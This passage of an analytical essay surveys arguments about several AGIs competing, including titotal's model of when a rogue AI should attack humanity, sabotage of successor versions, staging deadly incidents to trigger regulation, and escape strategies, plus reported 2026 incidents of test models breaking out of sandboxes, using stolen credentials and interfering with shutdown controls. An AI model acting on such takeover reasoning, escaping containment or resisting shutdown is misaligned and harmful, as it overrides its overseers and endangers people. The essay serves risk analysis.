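Competition could also change the AIs. Millidge worries that AIs that spend resources on humans will lose ground to those that don't. If helping humans slows an AI's growth by a tenth, it doubles nine times while a rival that doesn't help doubles ten times, and it ends up half as large. After the rival has doubled a hundred times, the helpful AI is about a thousandth as large. This can happen without any attacks, but laws that made every AI contribute the same share towards human welfare would prevent it.

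Wu nevertheless thinks humans are safer with several AIs than with one. Even if all of them are indifferent to humans, one might block another's attempt to exterminate humanity because it would benefit from the attempt's failure. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman catches both. But this protection lasts only while some AI finds humans useful against a rival, and humans would have much less power over the AIs than the fisherman has over the snipe and the clam.

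Millidge gives a better reason for optimism, which is that people would get more than one attempt. If the first AGI has bad goals but can't take over, its developers can learn from the failure and do better with the next one. The well-behaved AIs could also contain a bad one, much as societies contain criminals, provided that attack isn't much easier than defence. This works less well if all the AIs are trained similarly and share the same hidden fault. Another drawback is that the safeguards that stop a bad AI from seizing power would also stop a good one from disarming its dangerous rivals.

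A balance does not have to be peaceful, either. In the games that Millidge uses as a model, the two blocs typically fight each other for the rest of the match.

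## The view that several AGIs arrive and fight each other

Hanson and Millidge both give rival AIs some reason to keep each other around, as trading partners or as allies against a leader. The forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, considers what might happen if they had no such reason. In titotal's example, one AGI wants to turn as much of the universe as it can into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into pencils. Neither can use matter that the other has already used, so each will eventually have to destroy the other. The same would be true of two paperclip makers if one insisted on plastic and the other on metal.

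AGIs like these would nearly all have incompatible goals, so each would threaten the others as well as humans. titotal expects more AGIs to follow soon after the first, possibly at an accelerating rate, because companies would mass-produce anything so useful. If the first can't take over immediately, the result is a chaotic and mostly hidden war in which every AGI aims to destroy humanity and all the other AGIs.

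Titotal adopts the premise about goals only for the sake of argument, because many arguments that AI will kill everyone rely on it. *The bullseye framework*, titotal's overview of several essays, argues against the premise. It says that an AI that fanatically pursues one goal without limit benefits from doing so only if it conquers the world. Until then it wastes computing power on plotting, while a more flexible system uses all of its computing power for the job its developers reward. So the argument is only that anyone who expects such fanatics, and a takeoff too slow for the first to win at once, should also expect them to fight. Even fanatics might agree to divide the universe instead, an objection covered under "Whether rival AGIs would fight, bargain or merge".

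### The next version as a rival

In stories about an AI that plots for decades, the same program usually runs throughout, as if its developer never replaced it. Suppose version alpha's goal is to make blue paperclips, and the goal of its successor, beta, is to make red ones. If beta wins, alpha achieves none of its goal.

Alpha may survive for a while on old installations, but beta has fewer bugs, more training data and first use of any new research. Alpha's best chance is therefore to act before beta overtakes it, by sabotaging beta, secretly taking its place or attacking openly. A test build has even less time because its developers already plan to replace it.

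This is one reason titotal expects so many competitors. Three companies that each replace their model every two months would produce 90 versions in five years. But those versions would be rivals only if each one tried to keep its own goal, because an AI without a fixed goal has no reason to resist an upgrade.

A scheming AI might also do better to help train its successor than to fight it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, explores this. Its most dangerous AI, Agent-4, does much of its company's research and tries to steer that research so that later models share its goals. If this worked, the next version would be an ally. Agent-4 prepares to escape only when its developers seem likely to find out and shut it down.

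### When waiting pays

An AI that wants to take over the world can gather knowledge and resources if it waits to attack, but more rivals will appear. In titotal's model, the AI first has to defeat humanity, which it does with probability *P*. It then has to win a fight among *N* equally strong AIs, itself included, so its overall chance of success is *P*/*N*.

*N* is an effective number, because rivals aren't equal. If early AIs can use their head start to hold back newcomers, *N* grows more slowly than the actual count. *N* grows faster than the count if newcomers have the advantage, for instance because they have fewer bugs, or because people have given one of them control of an army or trained it to hunt other AIs.

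In titotal's first example, *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year. The table adds an illustrative growth rate for *N*, which starts at 1 and grows by 50% each year. The last three columns swap the two growth rates.

| Year | *P*, doubling | *N*, up by half | Chance of final success | *P*, up by half | *N*, doubling | Chance of final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% |
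| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 4 | 0.56% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 16 | 0.32% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% | 11.4% | 64 | 0.18% |
| 7 | 100% | 17.1 | 5.9% | 17.1% | 128 | 0.13% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% | 25.6% | 256 | 0.10% |

When *P* grows faster than *N*, the AI's chance of final success rises by a third every year until *P* reaches 100%. That happens after about 6.6 years, when *N* is nearly 15 and the chance is 6.8%. Waiting longer only adds rivals, so the AI should attack as soon as *P* reaches 100%. Humanity loses, and the AIs then fight each other over what is left.

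The AI may also prefer a quick plan to a reliable one. Suppose another plan can never have more than a 50% chance of beating humanity but is ready in three years, when *N* is only 3.4. Its chance of final success is nearly 15%, more than twice that of the plan that is certain to beat humanity.

When *N* grows faster than *P*, the AI's chance falls by a quarter every year from the first day. It should attack at once, although it will almost certainly fail, because its chance will never be better. This holds whatever the starting odds, even 0.001%. In this case titotal expects constant news of doomed attempts by weak AIs, such as a computer that tries to gas its developers or a program that fakes its own death and flees onto the internet.

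Under the model's assumptions, an AI loses nothing it cares about if its attack fails. But if staying obedient could get it something worth even 2% as much to it as total victory, obeying would be better than gambling on a 1% chance of winning everything. So the prediction of suicidal attacks depends heavily on AIs being fanatical, which titotal doubts.

### How takeoff speed enters the model

In a very fast takeoff, *P* reaches 100% while *N* is still 1, and the first AGI wins without fighting other AIs. This is Bostrom's single-winner scenario, and titotal accepts that rivals hardly matter in this case. A somewhat slower takeoff resembles the left side of the table, where the AIs bide their time, and an even slower one resembles the right side, where they attack as soon as they can.

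In the model, though, the choice between the two sides depends on whether an existing AI improves faster than new rivals appear, not on how many years takeoff lasts. If everything in the table happened ten times as fast, *P* would reach 100% after eight months instead of 6.6 years, but *N* would still be nearly 15 and the best chance would still be 6.8%. If every AGI needs an enormous data centre, *N* may barely grow even in a slow takeoff. Humans would then have fewer AGIs to watch, but each AGI would have more time to prepare.

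Because titotal thinks taking over the world is very hard and early AGI will be fairly dumb, titotal expects *N* to grow much faster than *P*, and finds that reassuring. Weak AIs would attack too early, fail, and alert people to the danger. People in AI safety call this a "warning shot". Millidge's point that developers can learn from a failed takeover applies here, and *The bullseye framework* adds that humans would guard against whatever the AI had tried and put more money into safety research.

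But *P*/*N* is the chance that one particular AI wins, and humans don't much care which AI defeats them. If 128 AIs each attack as soon as they appear, with a 1% chance of success each time, humanity has only a 28% chance of surviving them all. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attacker's chance, the total risk is about 2%, however many attacks follow. The risk would also be small if the first AIs each had a one-in-a-million chance of success. Humanity's safety therefore depends on attackers being weak or people learning quickly, and if neither is true, having many rivals increases the risk.

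The time between warnings matters too. An AI in this position attacks because it expects stronger AIs soon. If those AIs arrive a month later and also want to take over, people may not have time to do anything useful with the warning.

Like Wu, the draft paper *The polarity problem* considers several AGIs safer for humans than one, even though it uses "AGI" only for systems that plan strategically and seek power.

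### Sabotage, alliances and attacks on the leader

An AI that is falling behind could try to slow the arrival of rivals. Suppose the AI on the right side of the table spends three years on a plan that cuts the growth of *N* from 100% a year to 20%, but halves its own *P* once. Its chance of success first drops to about 0.2%, then rises to 2% by year 13, twice what it was on the first day. In titotal's version of this example, the AI also ends up at about 2%. If the plan takes six years, the chance never gets back above 0.5%, and the AI should have attacked at the start.

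The AI could spread viruses that sabotage AI companies, write security software that keeps new AIs contained, or arrange accidents for promising developers. The most obvious method, according to titotal, is to make people worry about AI safety. The AI could get a competitor to carry out an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people, so that governments restrict new AIs but keep the ones that seem safe.

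A ban on new AGIs that left the existing ones running would help any schemer among them, because the schemer would no longer need to hurry and could wait until it was likely to win. Regulators who imposed such a ban would also need to monitor the remaining AIs closely.

AIs could also pool their knowledge so that all of them improve faster, and kill any AI that refused to join. If their shared *P* grew faster than *N*, they could wait until they were sure to beat humanity. This is probably the worst outcome for humans, since a group can catch mistakes that a single AI would miss. But titotal doubts that such a group would last when every member plans to kill the others. An AI that improves slowly has reason to attack a faster one before the gap widens, and an AI that wants humans to trust it can betray the rest to win that trust. The members may also need different things from humanity. An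 AI that wants to maximise human happiness, even by drugging everyone, can't let its allies kill all the humans.

The AIs might instead gang up on the leader, as in Millidge's strategy games. This becomes likely if defeating humanity would also give an AI a decisive advantage over the others, because they could no longer leave that fight for later. Whenever one AI came close to defeating humanity, the rest would help humans stop it, much as Wu hopes. Humans would lose this help if they tried to shut off the electricity grid, because that would unite all the AIs against them. titotal notes that shutting everything down at once would kill every AI, while humanity lived without electricity for thousands of years. But the population was far smaller then, so this would be a terrible last resort.

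Different AIs could follow several of these strategies at once. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and then forms an alliance with the leading Chinese company's AI. They eventually estimate that they have a 10% chance of takeover and that their advantage will shrink, because an American rival has far more computing power. The logic of *P*/*N* implies that they should gamble everything. In the scenario, they try to provoke a world war, see that it probably won't escalate far enough, and then use the weapons they control to get a deal. Weak AIs may gain more by threatening an attack than by carrying it out.

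### Why the first attack would probably come too early

A sequel, *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024), reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that early attacks are rational. The name comes from a video of an online game in which a player called Leeroy Jenkins charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. If many AIs are plotting, the first to attack will be the one that most overestimates its chances, rather than the best planner.

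In the simplest simulation, 1,000 AIs each guess how many years of preparation they need. They need ten, and their guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two. Most of the AIs are roughly right, but the first attack typically comes after 3.8 years, long before the attacker is ready.

With only ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years. The first attack is on time only if none of them guesses too low, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. With three AIs, the probability rises to one in eight. By this reasoning, a world with only a handful of AGIs gets fewer useful warnings.

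In another version, new AIs arrive over five years. Later AIs guess more accurately and need less preparation, with the time required falling from ten years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature, because the older and worse AIs had a head start.

Well-prepared AIs did win in one version, where releases were spread over 50 years and the preparation time needed fell from 100 years to one. The early AIs were overconfident too, but they still expected to need so long that much better AIs overtook them. When titotal cut the starting preparation time from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. A well-prepared attack therefore comes first only if ability improves quickly and the early mistakes aren't too large.

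The simulations treat each AI's error as independent, which may be their weakest point. A thousand copies of one model would probably make the same mistake, so they would amount to a single guess. Models from different companies might also make similar mistakes if they were trained on similar data. An AI that understood this argument could correct for it by reasoning that if it is the first to think it is ready, it is probably wrong. The most overconfident AI may be the least likely to do so, but early attacks would still be rarer.

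In titotal's account, warnings could also come from sources other than rogue AIs. People could misuse AI for goals much easier than world conquest, such as seizing a company or a small country. A well-meaning AI could kill people by mistake, and the public might react much as it would to an AI rebellion.

### If AGIs obey their owners

AGIs could go to war even if none of them had goals of its own. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd assumes that researchers solve alignment, so they can make AIs do what people intend. Herd expects them to build AGIs that follow orders rather than act on humanity's values, because obedience is probably easier to build and lets developers correct mistakes, and because people who run AGI projects like power.

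The owners of the first AGI could then try a "pivotal act", an action that stops anyone else from developing one. In a slow takeoff, their AGI would have to sabotage existing projects with conventional hacking rather than anything like magic, and then monitor the world for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war. The owners might also be too afraid to try. If they don't, more and more people will control AGIs that can improve themselves.

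Then someone only has to order an AGI to hide and prepare an attack. It could build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth and use them to make itself more intelligent until it has a working weapon. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. All the players would be better off if nobody attacked, but each has reason to attack first. The first to attack probably wins, and will tend to be the most ruthless owner, because decent people are slower to risk mass destruction.

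Herd thinks a handful of governments might survive this for a while, as the nine nuclear powers have so far. If each owner had a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, five owners would have about a 60% chance of getting through a decade without one. A hundred owners would have less than a 40% chance of getting through a single year.

But if attacking first wins, the owners of the first AGI should be able to win by attacking before there is a second. A first strike really wins only if it is a pivotal act that stops others from building AGIs, since otherwise the attacker would soon face new rivals. If the owners of the first AGI can't stop others, it is hard to see how a later attacker could.

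Herd accepts that both need the same capabilities, and answers that the act could be feasible but so bloody that responsible people put it off until someone worse performs it. This saves the argument, but the danger now comes much more from the hesitation of whoever is ahead than from any technical obstacle in a slow takeoff. The objection also leaves out that an attacker who would accept ruling the ruins has many more methods to choose from than a responsible owner, who needs one that leaves civilisation standing. Herd's examples of the attacker's methods include faking messages that set off nuclear launches and changing the paths of asteroids.

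In later edits Herd moved some way towards the objection. Herd now thought the danger was so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky. Herd hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough to win over other governments. Success would prevent the many-sided war and leave the world close to unipolar.

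### The predictions and the record in 2026

One half of titotal's setting looks right, since several companies have strong models and some release a new version every few weeks. If today's models were AGIs with incompatible goals, *N* would be growing very fast.

Current language models don't clearly have fixed goals. The same model will write an advertisement for one customer and criticise it for the next, and it doesn't seem to serve any single purpose. An AI with a fixed goal would protect it from change, but this doesn't explain how the AI would come to have one. One possible answer, attributed to Yudkowsky in the discussion around *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, is that AIs with more stable goals are better at steering the future, so whatever process shapes AIs will tend to make their goals more stable. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, traces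 the expectation that AIs will have such goals to our intuitions, which come from minds that evolved. But *Foom & Doom 2* warns that many reasons for feeling comfortable about current language models apply less and less as the models change.

There has been a stream of incidents, the best known of which began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in what was supposed to be a highly isolated environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get information they needed for their task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers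 and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool OpenAI used to monitor its security.

Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called this a warning shot. The computer scientist John Thickstun was less alarmed, saying that the abilities that let models attack also help defenders, and that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money because investors take them as stories about powerful ones. That incentive is a good reason to be careful with OpenAI's interpretation of the break-in, but the break-in did happen.

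Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests before release. At the UK's AI Security Institute, agents went beyond their instructions in some test runs even when they could have finished the task as intended. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off safety filters, so they didn't have to escape a restricted environment. Scientific American writes that such agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage".

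Counts of incidents outside testing vary widely. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 18,000 conversations shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026 for cases in which AIs covertly pursued goals that conflicted with their users' wishes. They found nearly 700 incidents, and the number rose 4.9-fold over the period, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. An observatory run by the organisation behind the study later counted more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists only 30 incidents since 2022, as Mawson (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*.

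The difference is partly due to different definitions. Posts on X also depend on someone noticing the behaviour and reporting it, and most of the posters are software developers. Many incidents must go unreported, and growing use of AI agents would increase the count even if each agent behaved as well as before. The posts are better evidence that such behaviour is common than of how fast it is growing.

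Titotal's model of rival maximisers predicts hardly any of this. In the Hugging Face case, the models seem to have been overdoing a task humans gave them. The Vienna database includes agents that interfered with shutdown controls. That is closer to the prediction, since an AI that wanted to outlive its replacement might do the same, but an agent may also resist shutdown just to finish its task. None of these reports describes an AI that attacked a competitor to stop it from winning, or an old version that sabotaged a new one to save its own goals.

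By titotal's reasoning, that should count against the premise about goals. If every capable AI wanted to take over, there should be a huge number of clumsy attempts, because some of the AIs would be badly overconfident. Today's record looks more like titotal's other kind of warning, in which an AI without hostile aims causes harm. This is decent evidence about the models of 2026 but much weaker evidence about AGI, because present models may be too limited to form long-term plans of their own, and an AI that was good at hiding its aims would not show up in the record.

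Herd's scenario has a clearer early counterpart, because people already direct AIs to attack. Mawson cites an Anthropic report on groups of AI agents that carry out reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft with increasing autonomy. The report also covers a Russian espionage operation. But these are ordinary crimes and spying, and nobody has used an AI to try to disarm every other AI owner.

It is also unclear how much warnings help. titotal points to airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the decline of nuclear power after Chernobyl as evidence of how strongly people react to new threats. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it a fantasy that people will see a small disaster and simply do what safety advocates suggest. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. *Will there be warning shots?*,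 from If Anyone Builds It, says that people must prepare in advance to make use of one. NASA learned from the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew because its engineers could work out exactly what had gone wrong, which developers often can't do with an AI.

OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach but didn't prevent it. Since then, companies have added safeguards and politicians have called for new rules, but AI development has continued. titotal predicts a much stronger response, up to a worldwide ban, after a series of increasingly dangerous attacks that kill people.

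## The view that one project can win even in a slow takeoff

titotal assumes that in a slow takeoff the first AGI can't win quickly, so rivals have time to appear. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that one project might win anyway. In a post that AI Impacts republished, he accepted Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw a 30% or higher chance that one project, or one AI, would at some point be able to take over the world.

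Kokotajlo was estimating only what a project would be able to do. He thought a project that controlled its AI might decline to use such power, or use it only to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. An AI with its own goals might not show the same restraint.

### What a thirty-year lead was worth

Kokotajlo compared countries' military strength using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He rated Germany in 1939 about 400 points above both Poland and the entire world of 1910. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state had been at least 400 points above the whole world of thirty years earlier.

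His examples were mostly military. By 1860, he argued, a single iron-hulled steamship could defeat the best fleet of 1850, and those steamships were just as outmatched a decade or so later. Fighter planes facing planes thirty years older would keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. Any great power of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it. In his view, none of them took over the world because several states always shared the technological lead and kept each other in check.

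Thirty years of progress would take three years if progress were ten times faster, and less than four months if it were a hundred times faster. Technology projects often have leads of that size, so an ordinary lead at the start of takeoff might be enough for conquest.

One reader doubted that Germany would have won, because in 1939 it depended on foreign trade, and until 1941 on Soviet supplies that Tsarist Russia couldn't have matched. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed, or else spend a year or two adapting its industry and then conquer the world. The reader answered that Europe would fall as fast as the tanks arrived, but that Germany had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to conquer all of it, and the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel or steel. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. The reader added that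 armies could once live off captured food and weapons, but that by the First World War guns and railways differed too much from country to country. A more advanced army may get less use out of what it captures.

The objection applies only partly to AI. A leading project buys the same chips and electricity as its rivals, so it doesn't get a decade ahead of its suppliers. But suppliers can refuse to sell to it, and an AI that has designed a much better robot still needs a factory that can make the parts. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that no country can make advanced chips alone without a large short-term loss. In one of its examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every few weeks, because it would soon recover.

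The same reader also gave a real example of an army that was decades ahead of its opponent and still failed to control the country. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the invasion ended in political defeat.

### How a project could keep its lead

Kokotajlo often heard the claim that one project could pull ahead of everyone else only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He responded with a simple model in which projects find ideas and either publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own ideas and whatever others publish.

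Suppose the leader finds 12 ideas a year, nine rivals find 10 each, and each project publishes half of its ideas. After a year the leader can use its own 12 ideas and the 45 its rivals published, for a total of 57. Each rival can use its own 10, 40 from the other rivals and 6 from the leader, for a total of 56. The leader pulls ahead even though its rivals together find 90 ideas. If it publishes nothing, it still has 57, but each rival has only 50. Having more ideas should also help a project find the next ones faster, which would widen the gap.

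Secrets might leak, but Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster too, because they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but a whole economy leaks much more than a single company.

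A project that hoards its ideas also needs money. Kokotajlo thought a leader could survive for about five years without selling its best work, since DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept paying. Christiano objected that this would be much harder in a booming economy, because competitors that sold their technology would reinvest the proceeds and the backers of a secretive project would soon be poor by comparison. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, but suggested that a government could tax the booming economy to fund a secret project. Another reader suggested selling the AI's services without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

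Rivals could also form a coalition and stop sharing their research with the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking to each other. He expected two or three coalitions of similar strength to form, and regarded a successful coalition as just another project that might win.

In his own sketch of such a takeoff, the leading companies "go quiet" and the frontrunner's one-year lead shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches his thirty-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

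### A lead in ideas is not a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). One is the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks. The other is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present total, which is roughly the first number divided by the follower's yearly gain.

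If the leader has 100 hoarded ideas and the follower gains 100 a year, the lead is 12 months. If progress speeds up and the follower gains 1,000 a year, the same hoard is a lead of only 1.2 months. To stay a year ahead, the leader would then need a hoard of 1,000 ideas.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. They are 30 metres apart at 10 metres per second and 90 metres apart at 30 metres per second, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project hoards everything, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

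Now suppose that a strong tailwind, representing published research, provides most of the acceleration for both cars. The distance between them hardly changes, but at 30 metres per second the car behind covers a gap of just over 30 metres in about one second. Kokotajlo's example is a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. Its lead in time shrinks dramatically, even though its lead in ideas grows slightly.

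If a slow takeoff speeds up progress in general, keeping a three-year lead through it would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years was in the twentieth century. A leader can extend its lead by lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, and its reputation attracts talent and investors. More users may also give it more data. But Kokotajlo concluded that these advantages would have to be very strong to make up for the general speed-up.

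### What if power depends on the lead in ideas?

A reader of the review asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on a project's lead in ideas rather than in time. "Maybe", Kokotajlo replied, and called his model "a bit janky". If the reader is right, a lead of a few weeks could be as powerful as a lead of several years used to be.

Suppose that a country in the industrial era gained 100 ideas a year. A thirty-year lead over it would then equal 3,000 ideas. At ten times that pace, gaining 3,000 ideas takes three years, and at a hundred times, it takes 0.3 years. So when Kokotajlo shortened the necessary lead from thirty years to between 0.3 and 3 years, he was in effect already assuming that the necessary lead is a fixed number of ideas.

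On that assumption, a project that is 3,000 ideas ahead loses no power when faster progress shrinks its lead to months. But a project with a three-year lead at the old pace is only 300 ideas ahead, and acceleration alone doesn't increase that lead to 3,000. The original argument relied on that increase without justifying it.

A fixed number of ideas may also be the wrong measure. If both sides know ten times as much as before, an extra 3,000 ideas might make less difference. Alternatively, a single idea could be enough, as the ironclad nearly was at sea. Kokotajlo suggested checking whether the number of years needed for dominance had fallen as the world produced more ideas per year. Even if it had, the leader would still have to build and use something before its lead ran out. The section "Whether a lead of weeks or months is enough to disable a rival" covers that problem.

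### Why later AGIs might arrive faster and faster

The tailwind would also make later AGIs arrive at a growing rate, as titotal expects. Suppose that when the first AGI appears, seven other projects are 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 700 ideas short of building their own. Suppose also that published research gives every project 100 new ideas in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. One more AGI then arrives in the first year (at month 12), two in the second (months 18 and 24) and four in the third (months 27, 30, 33 and 36).

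None of these projects has gained on the others. The leader reads the same publications, so it is still 100 ideas ahead of the second project and 700 ahead of the last. If power depends on the lead in ideas, the first AGI dominates each newcomer as much as it did at the start, although it may now have to deal with seven of them.

If every project kept its research secret, there would be no tailwind. Projects that were a year apart would reach AGI a year apart, and the gaps in ideas between them would widen. The secrecy that helps one project win would therefore also slow the stream of later arrivals. A growing stream is most likely where projects publish a lot or copy each other easily. ("What would shorten or lengthen the gap once AI does AI research" covers secrecy and copying today.)

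### What Kokotajlo kept

Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a slow takeoff and that leads of that size are reasonably common, but he no longer thought such a lead would easily last. He told a reader that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", at least where many projects share in the progress. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because spying wouldn't speed up as much as research.

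Progress might also be concentrated in one place. Kokotajlo thought that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for it to win.

Suppose the world finds 1,000 ideas a year. The leader finds 300 and its closest rival 100, both keep theirs secret, and everyone else publishes the remaining 600. The leader then gains 900 ideas a year and the rival 700. After three years the leader has added 600 ideas to its lead, which would take the rival about ten months to gain. If the leader finds only 100 ideas a year and the rival 50, and the rest are still published, the leader adds 150 ideas to its lead in three years, which would take the rival two months to gain.

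So a 30% share makes a big difference, but 600 ideas is far short of 3,000. The leader would need 15 years to reach 3,000 at this pace, or a year and a half if everyone worked ten times faster. Both times would be shorter if the leader's extra ideas sped up its own research. Kokotajlo's 30% is much more convincing at the fast end of Christiano's range than at the slow end.

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models a similar contest between two economies. The leader starts with an advantage lasting 3 to 24 months, and the other settings vary at random across 4,000 runs. The follower eventually catches up in about a fifth of the runs, and this share hardly depends on how long the initial advantage lasts. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within twenty years, and this is more common when the initial advantage lasts longer.

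In 96% of those extreme cases, a larger technology gap makes the gap grow faster. In the remaining 4%, the leader nearly always won by spending its higher income on more hardware. But Sytsma sampled the parameter that controls the gap's growth uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value makes a larger gap grow faster, so more than 60% of all runs assumed this effect from the start. The results help show what a lasting lead requires, but they are poor evidence of how likely one is.

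### Countries and companies

Christiano agreed with part of Kokotajlo's argument. He wrote that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same.

Forethought explains how a country might pull ahead without a war. If AI can do all the work, a larger economy can build more AI workers and robots, so it may also grow faster. Suppose two economies have outputs of 2 and 1, and each one's annual growth rate is 2% times its output. The larger economy starts at 4% growth and the smaller at 2%. The larger is six times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 26 times after 24 years, although the smaller stays 25 years behind on the same growth path throughout.

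Trade and copying help other countries keep up with the leader. Countries that trade with each other grow as one large economy, so Forethought thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, even though its own companies would want to sell it abroad. Forethought considers this possible for the leading AI country, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort.

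Outgrowing the rest of the world would be much harder for a company. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company has nine months before a competitor catches up. To overtake the rest of the world by then, it would have to double its equipment every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Forethought first estimated that equipment would double once a year just after AGI, and at that rate nine doublings would take nine years. It later edited the piece to say that faster doubling was more plausible, since AI might improve a great deal before the industrial growth began.

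Kokotajlo thought a company might take over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery, rather than by outproducing or defeating the United States. The company's own AIs might have taken it over first. In an earlier discussion he cited Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and people and ruled it three years later. The example supports Kokotajlo's point that small groups can gain control of large ones. But Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic weakened his enemies, so superior technology explains less of his success.

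### Control through one crucial ability

A project may not need a large general lead to win. In 2016 Kaj Sotala, an AI risk researcher, argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a fast takeoff is sufficient for taking control but not necessary. An AI vastly better than humans at everything can overcome their defences, but an AI only somewhat better at one important kind of attack might manage it too, if the defences against that attack are weak.

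Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observes that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. If attack is easier than defence, a relatively small edge could be decisive. The AI could then stop improving long before superintelligence and still win, so it might matter little whether self-improvement would soon run into diminishing returns.

But if the AI runs on electricity from power stations that humans operate, destroying human society would also destroy the AI, unless it could run or rebuild whatever it depended on. This is much like Germany's fuel problem in 1939, except that the AI's problem gets easier as humans automate more of their infrastructure, as one of Sotala's readers noted. Sotala adds that an AI in immediate danger might attack before it could support itself, if it expected to lose everything otherwise.

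How capable an AI must be to seize control also depends on its goal. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could use very destructive methods. One whose goal is to make living people happy would have to take control without killing many of them, which probably takes more skill. So the first AI able to seize control may be one whose goal gives it little reason to limit the destruction.

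An AI might gain control without attacking. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes companies and governments gradually handing over more decisions because machines do the work faster and at lower cost, until AI runs large parts of society. A later post, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), presents a scenario in which an AI officially only advises Google on strategy. Its advice makes Google increasingly powerful, and code it writes secretly sabotages other AI projects until nobody can challenge the company. That would be a slow takeoff with a single winner, and the winner might never have been far ahead in general ability.

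Even so, the first project to build an AGI may not be the one that wins. Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, thinks a lone leader would probably soon have rivals, because competition in AI was already fierce. Like titotal, Sotala thinks competition could push AGIs to attack early, despite poor odds. To describe attacks that fall short of conquest, Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage", which means enough power to cause a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. Several AIs could have that much power at once, including some that could never rule the world.

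## How long rivals have taken to match a first success

Sotala expected a lone leader to have rivals soon, and Bostrom considered a lag of a few months to a few years typical. Races during the Cold War and among AI developers show how long rivals have taken to match a first success.

### Bombs, satellites and astronauts

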